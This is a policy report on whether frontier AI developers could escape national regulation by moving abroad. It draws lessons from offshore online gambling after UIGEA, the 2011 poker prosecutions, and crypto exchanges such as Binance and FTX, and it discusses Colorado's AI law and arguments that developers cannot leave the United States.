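# Keeping AI developers under oversight if they move abroad: what offshore betting and crypto exchanges show

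## How betting sites and crypto exchanges moved abroad

An offshore provider is a company that serves customers in one country from a base in another, usually without a licence from the customers' government. Online betting developed this way in the 1990s. Cryptocurrency exchanges, the websites where people buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin, followed in the late 2010s. In both industries, some governments welcomed the business, and many providers used bases in those countries to reach customers in countries that restricted or banned it.

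Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, also sell over the internet, and they may likewise leave a country that regulates them strictly. In this report, the origin country is the one whose rules a provider leaves to avoid, the base country is where the provider is registered or has its operations after leaving, and the customer country is where its users live. One state can be both origin and customer country, as China was for its crypto exchanges in 2017.

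### Betting, 1994 to 2011

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean island state, passed its Free Trade and Processing Act in 1994, and MercoPress (2026) traces the first licences for internet betting to that law. The first online casinos seem to have opened a little later, in 1995 or 1996, and included the Antiguan InterCasino, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Internet Gambling*. Antigua courted the business because, like Monte Carlo and Nevada before it, it had few other resources and hoped that tolerating gambling would help it develop, according to *Online island pioneer* (2013).

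Other small jurisdictions competed for the same companies. By the late 1990s Gibraltar, Malta and Kahnawake, a Mohawk territory in Canada, were licensing sites aimed at North American and European players. In Curaçao, in the Dutch Caribbean, companies that held "master" licences issued sub-licences to other operators. The authorities tolerated this practice, according to Advennt's *Curaçao Online Gaming Overview*, a service provider's guide.

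Worldwide revenue from internet gambling rose from $300 million in 1997 to $651 million in 1998, according to one estimate in *Internet Gambling*, a chapter of the National Gambling Impact Study Commission's 1999 report on gambling in the United States. The commission listed some two dozen countries and territories with licensing laws. Three years later the number had passed 50, according to GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002), a study by the auditors of the US Congress. GAO also reported that operators had set up about 1,800 sites outside the United States since the mid-1990s, and that American customers supplied 50 to 70 percent of revenue.

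Very little of this business had to be physically present in the base country. Antigua challenged American gambling laws at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the arbitrator's decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), records both sides' claims about the industry. Antigua's licence-holders employed an average of about 450 people between 2002 and 2006, while five of them had reported gross profits of $895.7 million for 2005. Antigua said that the operators' largest expenses (banking, advertising, servers and software) were incurred mostly or entirely elsewhere. It had a motive to say so, since it needed to explain why such large revenues did not appear in its national statistics, but the arbitrator thought the explanation could well be right. Antigua also claimed that many operators had left for Europe between 2001 and 2003 because they thought American prosecutors were less likely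 to pursue them there. The United States attributed Antigua's losses to ordinary competition.

The United States then targeted payments with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA), which became law on 13 October 2006 and made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most forms of payment for unlawful online bets. Within two days of the vote in Congress, PartyGaming, the London-listed owner of PartyPoker, announced that it would stop taking American players, and the other listed companies followed (Rose, 2010, *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S*). Several large private companies, including PokerStars and Full Tilt, stayed and took over the customers that PartyGaming had given up. The listed companies may have left partly because, according to a remark Antigua made at the WTO, American prosecutors had used listed companies' public filings as a basis for criminal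 complaints.

The private companies stayed in the US market for another four and a half years. Three days after UIGEA became law, Absolute Poker explained that it was staying because Congress had "no control over" its payments. On 15 April 2011, federal prosecutors unsealed charges of bank fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling against eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, described the companies as "located offshore". Eight of the defendants were outside the United States that day, and the listed residences included the Isle of Man, Ireland and Costa Rica. The prosecutors also seized five internet domain names and obtained an order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries.

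### Crypto exchanges, 2017 to 2025

China moved against crypto in two steps. On 4 September 2017 its central bank and six other agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling new digital tokens, with immediate effect (Conventus Law (2017) describes the statement). Eleven days later, as Fortune (2017) reported, a government notice gave the exchanges until midnight to announce when they would stop trading. BTC China chose 30 September. OKCoin and Huobi chose 31 October for trading between bitcoin and the yuan, and at least 20 smaller exchanges also closed, by the count in the South China Morning Post's *Why has China declared war on bitcoin and digital currencies?*

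By July 2018, China's central bank considered that 88 trading platforms had "basically all safely withdrawn from the market", and the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had dropped from over 90 percent to under 1 percent, according to the Law Library of Congress. The yuan's share is based on the currency people paid in, so it would not include Chinese customers who traded on foreign exchanges in other currencies.

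Binance, later the largest crypto exchange in the world, had started in Hong Kong only weeks before. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had moved it to Japan by September 2017. About six months later, after a warning from Japanese regulators, Binance was reportedly moving to Malta. Protos' *Binance ‘Chutes and Ladders’ ends where it started* questions how real that move was, and notes that news organisations kept calling Binance a Hong Kong company for nearly two years after it left. Zhao treated the lack of a fixed office as a matter of principle, saying in 2020, "Wherever I sit is going to be the Binance office." The company appeared to settle on a headquarters, in Abu Dhabi, only in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

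FTX, a rival exchange, moved although no ban forced it to. It opened in May 2019 and ran its business from Hong Kong. On 20 September 2021 it announced that its Bahamian subsidiary had regulatory approval, and on 24 September a spokesperson confirmed that the headquarters had moved to the Bahamas (CoinDesk, *FTX Moves Headquarters From Hong Kong to Bahamas*, 2021). In a speech on 4 October, Prime Minister Philip Davis credited a new Bahamian law on digital assets and hoped for "the beginning of a trend" (Davis, *Remarks*, 2021). FTX held a ground-breaking ceremony for a $60 million headquarters in April 2022 and collapsed that November. Local builders told Fortune that construction never started (Fortune, 2022).

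FTX Trading Ltd., the parent company of the international exchange, was incorporated in yet another country, Antigua, according to the executive who took over in the bankruptcy (Ray, 2022, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*). The same filing shows that the international exchange did not accept American users, who had a separate exchange, FTX US, under a Delaware company with American registrations.

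### Four events that share a name

People say "going offshore" of all these cases, though what happened differs, and so does what the first country can do about it.

| Event | Case | What the country can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| The registration is, or moves, abroad | FTX's parent company was Antiguan while the business ran from Hong Kong | Staff, offices and machines on its soil |
| Staff and servers move | Binance left Hong Kong for Japan in 2017 | Local customers, and the banks and other firms that connect them to the provider |
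| The provider drops a country's customers | PartyGaming left the American market in 2006 | Past conduct, and a provider's hope of coming back |
| A new provider starts abroad | InterCasino opened in Antigua in the mid-1990s | Local customers and the firms that connect them to the provider |

PartyGaming, an example of the entry about past conduct, later paid $105 million to settle with the US Justice Department over the years when it took American bets. Rose thought it did so partly to clear the way for a return to the US market.

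Much of offshore betting belongs in the last row, which matters for AI rules because measures that make it harder to leave a country do nothing about a company that was never there. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, avoids this problem by defining offshore firms without regard to their history. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026) counts as offshore any crypto firm created under one jurisdiction's laws that serves clients living in another, whether or not it has a physical presence where it was created. A provider that drops a country's customers is therefore no longer offshore from that country's point of view. This is reasonable for betting but may not be for AI.

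### How developers make and sell an AI model

To build a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents specialised chips, by the tens of thousands or more, housed in data centres that need large supplies of electricity and cooling. The chips and data centres together are called compute. During training, software runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the data better. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out tasks. The developer tests the result and often uses it internally for a while before outsiders can.

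Developers then mostly sell access to the model. The weights stay in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights, and anyone with enough compute can download and run these open-weight models.

Training an AI model requires a fixed place, and so does running it for customers, though the developer can spread the latter over many smaller sites and shift it between them. The model's weights don't need a fixed place, since a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. An AI company can change where it is registered as easily as a betting company can, and its staff can move if they are willing. In 1999 the gambling commission worried that offshore operators could move or remove a betting site "within minutes". Nobody can do that with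 a large data centre, but the data centre need not be in the developer's own country, and engineers can direct a training run from a different continent.

In *Offshore*, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation, which its home country forbids. The firm uses a holding company in Bermuda, a model licensed from an Irish firm, training data from a country with weak privacy law and a rented data centre in Brazil, and it sends the profits to Guernsey. The scenario is plausible, but it relies on a model that the Irish firm has already built, so it is better evidence about the misuse of existing models than about whether a frontier developer could move its training. Nussbaum grants that the most effective systems in 2023 were large, expensive and controlled by big firms with much to lose, and he expects smaller models to spread to less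 careful owners.

### What counts as effective oversight

What a regulator can still do about a company matters more to it than whether the company has "left". Oversight of an AI developer is effective if a regulator can find out what the developer is doing, make it change, and make it stop. Finding out means learning which models the developer is training, what they can do, and how well it guards them, including unreleased models. Making it change means requiring, for example, more testing or better security. Making it stop means halting a training run or taking a model out of use. The regulator has to do this in time, because no regulator can recall every copy of a model once the developer has published its weights.

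A government can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A state that blocks a betting site stops some of its sales but learns nothing about the company. On paper, Antigua was at least partly in the opposite position. Its gaming directorate could examine each licence-holder's accounts once a year, but the region's central bank could not require the same companies to supply figures for national statistics.

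The American poker case came close to passing all three for American players. Shortly after the charges, PokerStars and Full Tilt signed agreements, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, that barred deposits from the United States, let American players withdraw their money and required an independent monitor to check compliance. But they expressly allowed both companies to keep offering real-money poker to players elsewhere.

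### Whom the rules protect

American prosecutors could accept that last term because gambling law mainly protects gamblers. The dangers that the gambling commission listed in 1999 fell mostly on the people placing the bets: minors, addicts, and players whom a dishonest site might cheat or refuse to pay. China likewise said that it was limiting risks as consumers rushed into a speculative market. But the commission also worried about money laundering, and FATF's report on offshore crypto firms is largely about fraud and the financing of terrorism, whose victims may never have opened an account. Still, most of the harm to a country comes from its own residents using the service, and it shrinks when they stop.

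Some AI risks also fall on the people who use the product, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or careless handling of a user's private data, and the betting record should apply to those fairly directly. Other risks affect people who are not users, like the voters in Nussbaum's example, who never use the model that misleads them. Some dangers also arise without any sale. A thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that the developer uses only internally can still help someone build a weapon or act in ways its makers did not intend. When PartyGaming closed its tables to Americans, it stopped exposing them to the harms that American gambling law was meant to prevent. A frontier developer that cut off American customers but kept training abroad would leave Americans exposed to these other dangers, and their government would probably know less about them than before.

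## Judging whether an AI developer can leave, and would

Companies often say they might leave while legislators are still deciding on a rule, and they don't always say what kind of move they mean. To judge such a threat, a legislator needs to know what would move, what the move would cost the company, whether any government could stop it, and whether the company would escape the rule by leaving. Often it would not, because many rules apply to anyone who does business in a place.

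### What a developer would have to move

Betting sites and crypto exchanges could move nearly everything they needed abroad and keep serving the same customers. A frontier AI developer has more to move, including some very heavy equipment.

| What has to move | Betting site | Crypto exchange | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Easy; dozens of countries offered licences | Easy; FTX's parent company was Antiguan while the business ran from Hong Kong | Easy, but changes little by itself |
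| Staff | Few needed in the base country | Few needed in any one place; Binance did without a fixed office for years | Hundreds or thousands of specialists, who may refuse to go |
| Software or weights | A website, which the operator can copy in minutes | Trading software and the keys to customers' coins | Weights that fit on a portable drive, though a government can forbid the transfer |
| Machines | Ordinary servers, available almost anywhere | Ordinary servers, available almost anywhere | Very large numbers of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them |
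| Money | A way to take deposits and pay winnings | Banks for ordinary currency; none for deposits in crypto | Billions of dollars from investors before the revenue arrives, as well as banks |
| Customers | Stay where they are | Stay where they are | Stay where they are |

AI developers differ most from offshore betting companies and crypto exchanges in the machines and money they need, and no betting company ever faced costs on this scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expected America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of the country's economic output. It put the American share of the build-out at almost three-quarters as of May 2025.

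Weights are the easiest asset to move, but they lose commercial value quickly. A developer that left with its weights but too little compute to train a successor could sell access to its current model for a while, as competitors trained better ones. This should reassure a government worried about losing an industry, but less so one worried about misuse, because a model that has fallen behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

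### Threats and departures

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it went on serving Europeans after the Act entered into force in August 2024. Altman was talking about dropping customers, as PartyGaming dropped its American ones in 2006. OpenAI was an American company, so its registration, main research staff and training would have stayed where they were. OpenAI would have lost its EU sales, and the EU would have lost its main hold over OpenAI, which was the company's wish to sell there. The quick retraction is some evidence that OpenAI never planned to leave.

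Colorado has a fuller record, because companies there threatened to leave, left, sued and lobbied over the same few years. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in "high-stakes" decisions, such as those on jobs and health care. More than 300 business leaders argued that regulation was driving companies out, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, complained about regulatory delays to its projects. He said that North Carolina and Texas would love to have the company, and added, "We might leave." State Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the AI law, called the threats "a scare tactic".

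It is hard to establish how many companies left Colorado. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 since 2019, but that figure includes some that were never in the state and had only considered a site there before they chose one elsewhere. The count also begins five years before the AI law passed. Governor Jared Polis replied that "far more" companies were moving in than out. Neither claim separates the effect of the AI law from that of the state's labour and environmental rules, which the same business leaders disliked.

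The best-known departure was Palantir's. The data-analysis company, worth more than $300 billion, announced in a one-sentence post on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Colorado Sun reported that Governor Jared Polis had no warning and asked for a meeting to find out whether the state would lose any jobs. He believed that as many as 600 people worked for Palantir in Colorado, directly or indirectly.

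When Palantir moved its head office from Denver to the Miami area, little more than the address seems to have changed at first. The new head office was in a co-working space north of Miami, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American securities regulators, shows that it remained a Delaware company and still leased one of its principal properties in Denver. The list of principal properties also includes Palo Alto, which Palantir left for Denver in 2020, but nowhere in Florida. A passage on climate risks refers to "our Colorado headquarters".

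It is also doubtful that the AI law drove the move. Palantir had named the law in securities filings as a potential burden, as PYMNTS points out, but the passage in its annual report also names the EU's AI Act and the laws of California, Utah and Texas. The report also lists protests among Palantir's business risks, which may be more relevant. The Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a 'risk factor' for tech firm* reports that activists had spent the past year demonstrating at the company's Denver headquarters over its work for immigration enforcement. Moving the headquarters would probably not have freed Palantir from the law anyway. Critics feared the law would impose costs on any company with employees, customers or other stakeholders in Colorado, as the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains, and Palantir still had an office there.

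Elon Musk's company xAI went to court instead of leaving. The US Justice Department intervened on its side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing its 2024 AI law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On 14 May Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, so the 2024 law never came into force. The threats to leave may have contributed, but the lawsuit, the federal intervention and a working group convened by the governor also added pressure to change the law, and it isn't possible to say how much each mattered. Companies that stayed in Colorado got relief from the law without moving.

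### The argument that frontier developers cannot leave the United States

A frontier developer trying to escape American regulation altogether would have to go much further than Palantir did. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could prevent such a move and probably would.

According to Redwood, a developer that moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting computing from American cloud companies would still be exposed to the American government, which could give orders to those companies. To leave fully, the developer would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, out of the country.

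An AI developer could hardly move abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate, and the press would notice. Smugglers usually move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but Redwood thinks a frontier developer would need to move millions. Those chips sit in a limited number of data centres, which the government could easily watch. Any American bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped after the government forbade the move would also be breaking the law.

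The president could forbid such a move without Congress. Export controls on advanced chips apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad without selling them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also allows the president to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks this condition would be easy to meet. It also thinks a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs makes little difference, because a ban on a transaction, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

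If the developer abandoned its American assets and started again, Redwood thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The government could also press chipmakers anywhere to refuse to supply the company, because they depend on American equipment and software, and every major bank that wants to do business in America would have to avoid it. Redwood doubts that researchers would remember enough to make up for the lost weights and code.

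The remaining premise is that the government would want to act. Redwood compares the likely reaction to the one Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, would face if it announced a move to Canada. In July 2025, the White House called dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip sales. The Trump administration has been more relaxed about selling chips abroad, which seems to count against the premise. Redwood replies that American companies profit from chip sales, and that a government can stop future sales more easily than it can make a company come home.

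If these premises hold, a developer's threat to leave the United States is not credible and legislators can discount it.

The premise about legal powers now has some direct support. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both offline the same day, but called the matter a "misunderstanding" and objected that the order did not specify the security concern. Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

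The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often used this power for chip sales to China, though never so broadly. No export control had applied to either model before that day.

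This last detail suggests that taking these models' weights abroad was not already illegal, though Redwood writes as if it would be. But it also helps Redwood's case, because the government could make it illegal in an afternoon. The episode can't show how well such an order works against a developer determined to leave, since Anthropic was not trying to leave and obeyed at once. An order to stop exporting weights also comes too late if a copy is already abroad.

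The same episode makes the premise about political will look less secure. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models before release if their developers volunteered. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced the end of the previous administration's AI export rule, saying it burdened companies. The government changed its approach quickly and could change it again. Some observers also suspected that it had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Such treatment gives a developer more reason to want part of its business elsewhere.

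### Ways out that the argument may miss

Redwood mostly imagines a public announcement followed by an uproar. A developer could instead stay where it is and put its next office, share listing and data centre abroad. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's clash with the Department of War, British officials sketched proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Neither step would take Anthropic out of American reach, but a president who wanted to forbid them would have to justify stopping a company from expanding or listing its shares in an allied country.

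Redwood expects substantial backlash even if a developer moves abroad gradually, and thinks the developer would still find it very hard to do without American banks and cloud providers. This seems right for the next few years but less convincing over a decade, because developers keep buying new chips and the location of the old ones matters less and less.

Some of the new chips are already going abroad, often for reasons unrelated to escaping oversight. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists slow grid connections, permits, local opposition and proposed state moratoriums on new data centres as obstacles in the United States. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and investment, and in May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A contributor to the career-advice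 organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that developers would also like to reduce their exposure to a political backlash in the United States, but that this is practical only if building elsewhere is not too slow.

A data centre abroad may still be within American reach if an American company runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public information about 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

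The American share within this sample could be much higher, because projects worth 36 percent of the total had no identifiable operator. If American companies ran all of them, the share would be 84 percent. For the world as a whole, however, the estimate may be too high, because the data probably undercount Chinese operators. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim over an operator does not amount to control, because the host country has a claim too. Brookings worries that host governments could use their claims as leverage in a dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make this leverage hard to undo. A developer that had difficulty leaving the United States would also have difficulty leaving its new base.

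Staff can also leave without the company. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and nobody treated this as an American company escaping. Redwood accepts that its measures would probably not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but relies on the claim that they could not catch up without the weights, the capital and the chips. Lacking these is a serious obstacle for a new company that wants to reach the frontier. The American government could also use its hold over chip supply, but it would be acting against a foreign company that had done nothing except hire people, perhaps in an allied country. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, go further and argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

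For anyone designing safety rules, the most serious weakness is that keeping a developer in the country depends on a president who wants to. Redwood expects the president to want this for reasons of national power. But if Congress passed a strict safety law that the president thought was a mistake, the president might let developers move their training to the Gulf and present this as the spread of American technology. Preventing a company from leaving also does not put it under oversight. In Colorado, for example, the federal government sided with a developer against the state's AI law.

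### Flags of convenience

The opposite prediction is that small countries will attract AI companies as Panama and Liberia attracted ships. Shipowners often register a vessel under a foreign "flag of convenience" to get lower taxes and looser rules. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an opinion piece first published in July 2025, notes that the American share of registered shipping capacity fell from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now have more than half. The piece suggests that the same could happen to AI if the United States tries to license it, and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as the likely winners.

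A developer that registers in El Salvador is like a shipowner who changes flags but keeps the same ship and routes. Its chips stay where they were, and the government there still has power over them. Most of the attractions described in the piece are ones that matter to a small company. Estonia doesn't tax reinvested profits and lets companies incorporate entirely online, while El Salvador exempts technology companies from income and capital gains tax. Estonia is also in the EU, so a company that moves there would be subject to the AI Act.

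The piece says competition cut the cost of an AI model from $100 million to $30 in under 60 days, which is a reason to think size will stop mattering. If frontier models became that cheap, Redwood's argument would fail, because a developer would no longer need anything a government could withhold. But the $670 billion that American companies planned to spend in 2026 suggests that staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. Cheap models make flags of convenience more plausible for companies well behind the frontier, and for those that build products on someone else's model, like the misinformation firm in Nussbaum's scenario.

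The United Arab Emirates is the strongest of the four candidates because it has energy, capital and an agreement to host frontier data centres. But it made that agreement with the American government, and it would need American consent for more chips. A developer that moved there would probably not be beyond the American government's reach, though it might be harder for other governments to reach.

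### Smaller countries and US states

Redwood's argument is about the United States only, and several of its premises fail elsewhere. Britain or Canada could forbid a developer to export chips from its territory, but a frontier developer is likely to keep most of its chips in America. Neither country can cut a company off from nearly every major bank, or make chipmakers around the world refuse the company's orders. The United States could even welcome a developer that wanted to leave a smaller country. The smaller country's leverage would come from its customers and from staff who may not want to emigrate. It would be safer for such a country to assume that a developer can leave, and to write rules that still apply if the developer does.

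A US state has even fewer ways to keep a company from leaving. It has no export controls, and it can't stop a business from moving to another state. But a company that leaves a state also escapes less oversight. A developer that moves from California to Texas is still subject to federal law, and to any California law that covers companies with customers in California.

For a state, then, the threat to take seriously is that a company will stop serving it altogether, as Altman threatened to do in the EU. Taft reports that many in the technology industry expected Colorado's original law to have this effect. Whether a company would leave depends mainly on how much revenue it would lose, and Colorado has far fewer customers than the EU.

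## What happened to customers when providers moved abroad

When a provider stops serving a country, its customers there can give up the service or switch to another provider. American poker players had this choice in October 2006, when UIGEA, the law against payments for unlawful online bets, drove out the publicly listed companies but not several large private ones. Within five years, many of the players who continued could not withdraw their money.

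### Who stayed in the American market

PartyGaming had a great deal to lose whether it stayed in the United States or left. The United States was its largest market, and when the company listed in London in June 2005, investors valued it at $8.46 billion, more than British Airways. The listed gambling companies still left the United States, even though Rose puts the fall in their value at $8 billion in a single day.

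Their directors had reason to be afraid, because the American authorities had recently arrested senior figures from two other companies, BetOnSports and Sportingbet, as they passed through American airports. Many bankers had also joined the industry late, believing that its companies were respectable, licensed corporations. *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act* (Rose, 2006) reports that at the first sign of trouble these bankers demanded that their companies obey every American law, even if that meant losing 85 percent of their customers. One of Rose's clients, an executive at a private poker company, left the industry even though Rose had advised him that the law did not greatly increase his personal risk.

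A provider thinking of defying a ban has to weigh the profit from staying against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Punishment does more harm to a listed company, which has a share price, large banks and directors who want to travel, than to a private company whose owners live abroad and publish no accounts. The profit from staying also grows as competitors leave, because their customers still want to play. Rose compares the private poker sites to a car seller who finds that General Motors and Toyota have abandoned the American market. A weakly enforced ban therefore tends to move customers towards the providers most willing to take legal risks, even if those providers behave no differently from before.

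Rose, who had clients in the industry, called UIGEA "an anti-consumer protection law" for this reason. He also thought many of the companies that stayed were "excellent, honest operations", and a company willing to break a gambling law will not necessarily cheat its players.

Most frontier developers resemble PartyGaming more than PokerStars. They depend on outside investors, large business customers and American cloud companies, so a developer that could not accept a country's rule would probably drop its customers there openly rather than serve them illegally. Those customers might then turn to a foreign developer with nothing to lose in that country, or to a small firm that runs an open-weight model on rented machines. Users in the country could then suffer more harm than before.

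The effect on the risks of frontier training is less clear. A small firm that picks up abandoned customers cannot build a frontier model, so their move to that firm need not make the most dangerous systems more common. But PokerStars became the largest poker site in the world, and the customers PartyGaming gave up must have helped it grow. AI developers use revenue to buy compute, so if the customers move to another developer, a ban could help finance the less careful of the two competitors.

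### What poker players got back after 2011

PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker were all holding American players' money when prosecutors brought charges in April 2011. Their players had very different experiences after that.

| Site | Money available to repay players | First repayments to American players |
|---|---|---|
| PokerStars | Enough to cover their balances | Within about two weeks |
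| Full Tilt | About $60 million in the bank, against about $390 million owed worldwide | February 2014, almost three years later |
| Absolute Poker | Far too little; the company became insolvent | 2017, about six years later |

The figures for Full Tilt come from a complaint that the prosecutors filed in September 2011 and describe its position on 31 March, two weeks before the charges. It owed about $150 million of the total to Americans. According to the prosecutors, Full Tilt had credited players with some $130 million in deposits that it never managed to collect from their banks, and had paid its owners more than $400 million since 2007. The American campaign against payments probably contributed to the uncollected deposits, because it made it so difficult to process them honestly, but it does not explain why the company kept paying its owners.

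Players outside the United States also suffered, although UIGEA was not aimed at them. Full Tilt stopped all play at the end of June 2011, and these players could not withdraw their balances until November 2012.

Full Tilt's players recovered their money largely because a richer competitor wanted to settle its own case. In July 2012 PokerStars settled with the Justice Department for $731 million and acquired Full Tilt, and some of the money went to Full Tilt's players, according to Casino Vendors' *Poker's Black Friday* (2021). The people who had run Full Tilt contributed much less. Howard Lederer, a famous player who had made tens of millions of dollars from the site, settled a $42.5 million civil claim by giving up $2.5 million in cash and assets. No competitor stepped in to rescue Absolute Poker.

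Three companies are too few to show how often a provider that defies a ban also mishandles its customers' money. We also can't know how the listed companies would have treated American players if they had stayed. They would at least have had to publish audited accounts, which make a gap as large as Full Tilt's harder to hide.

It seems clear that players were bad at judging which of the three sites were sound. PokerStars and Full Tilt looked equally solid until Full Tilt could not pay its players. In 2007, players accused Absolute Poker of having an account whose user could see opponents' hidden cards, and the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed the site, opened an investigation. Despite this warning, the site still belonged to one of the world's ten largest poker networks when the prosecutors acted in 2011.

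### FTX's customers in Japan and elsewhere

FTX allows a closer comparison, because one group of companies ran exchanges under different countries' rules. When the group filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about $8 billion was missing from its international exchange. That exchange had let a trading firm owned mainly by FTX's founder use customers' deposits. Customers of the group's subsidiary FTX Japan could withdraw their money and coins from 21 February 2023. The international exchange's customers received nothing until 18 February 2025, and the first payments went only to people with claims of $50,000 or less.

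Japan wrote strict rules for crypto exchanges after two Tokyo exchanges failed to protect their customers: Mt. Gox, which collapsed in 2014, and Coincheck, which lost coins to theft in 2018. From 2020, exchanges had to place customers' yen with a trust company, keep customers' coins separate from their own, and store at least 95 percent of customers' coins offline. In December 2022, FTX Japan announced that under Japanese law its customers' assets should not form part of the bankruptcy, so other creditors would have no claim on them.

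The Japanese customers could withdraw their actual coins, while the bankruptcy plan gave the international customers the dollar value of their coins in November 2022, plus interest. An international customer who had held bitcoin therefore missed a more than fivefold rise in its price, even though the plan counted small claims as repaid in full.

The custody rules were not the only difference:

- FTX Japan was far smaller than the international exchange.
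- It had been a separate company until FTX bought it in 2022, and it still had a working platform, called Liquid, through which it could return the assets.
- Japanese regulators ordered it to suspend business and keep its assets in the country on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy.
- The international exchange's administrators had to trace money through more than a hundred companies and check claims from customers in many countries.

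These differences probably account for part of the two-year gap. Even with perfect custody rules, the international customers might have waited much longer than three months. But the rules are the best explanation for why FTX Japan still had its customers' assets to return.

Customers of FTX US, the group's separate exchange for Americans, also waited until 2025, so using a provider in their own country was not enough to protect them. The Japanese customers had the advantage of a specific rule, already in force before anything went wrong, about where their assets had to be, and a regulator that could act on the day it was needed.

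Customers usually leave conversations and business files with an AI company, and sometimes models that the developer has adapted for them, rather than large sums of money. They may also organise their work around the service. A government could copy the Japanese approach by requiring developers to keep such data where a local court can order its return, or to let customers export it in a usable form at any time. It would need to impose this requirement while the developer still wanted to operate in the country.

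### Why gamblers use unlicensed sites

Some customers of offshore providers seek out an unlicensed site, and others don't know they are using one. The best evidence comes from Britain, where foreign betting companies can get a licence, so people who use unlicensed sites have plenty of legal alternatives.

In April 2024 the research firm Yonder surveyed 1,007 people who had recently gambled online, then held interviews and focus groups. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, published the results in *Illegal online gambling* (2025). After reading a short explanation of what a licence requires, 5 percent of respondents said they used both licensed and unlicensed sites, and 4 percent said they used only unlicensed ones. Another 6 percent had used unlicensed sites in the past. The Commission warns that these figures are not estimates of how common illegal gambling is, partly because respondents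 were often wrong about which sites were licensed. Of the 36 sites they named as unlicensed, six had licences. Some interviewees realised only during the research that they had used an illegal site.

Better bonuses or sign-up offers attracted half of the 97 respondents who had used unlicensed sites, and games or bets that licensed sites did not have attracted 34 percent. People also liked being able to join with little or no proof of age or identity. Search engines were the most common way of finding the sites, at 35 percent, just ahead of word of mouth.

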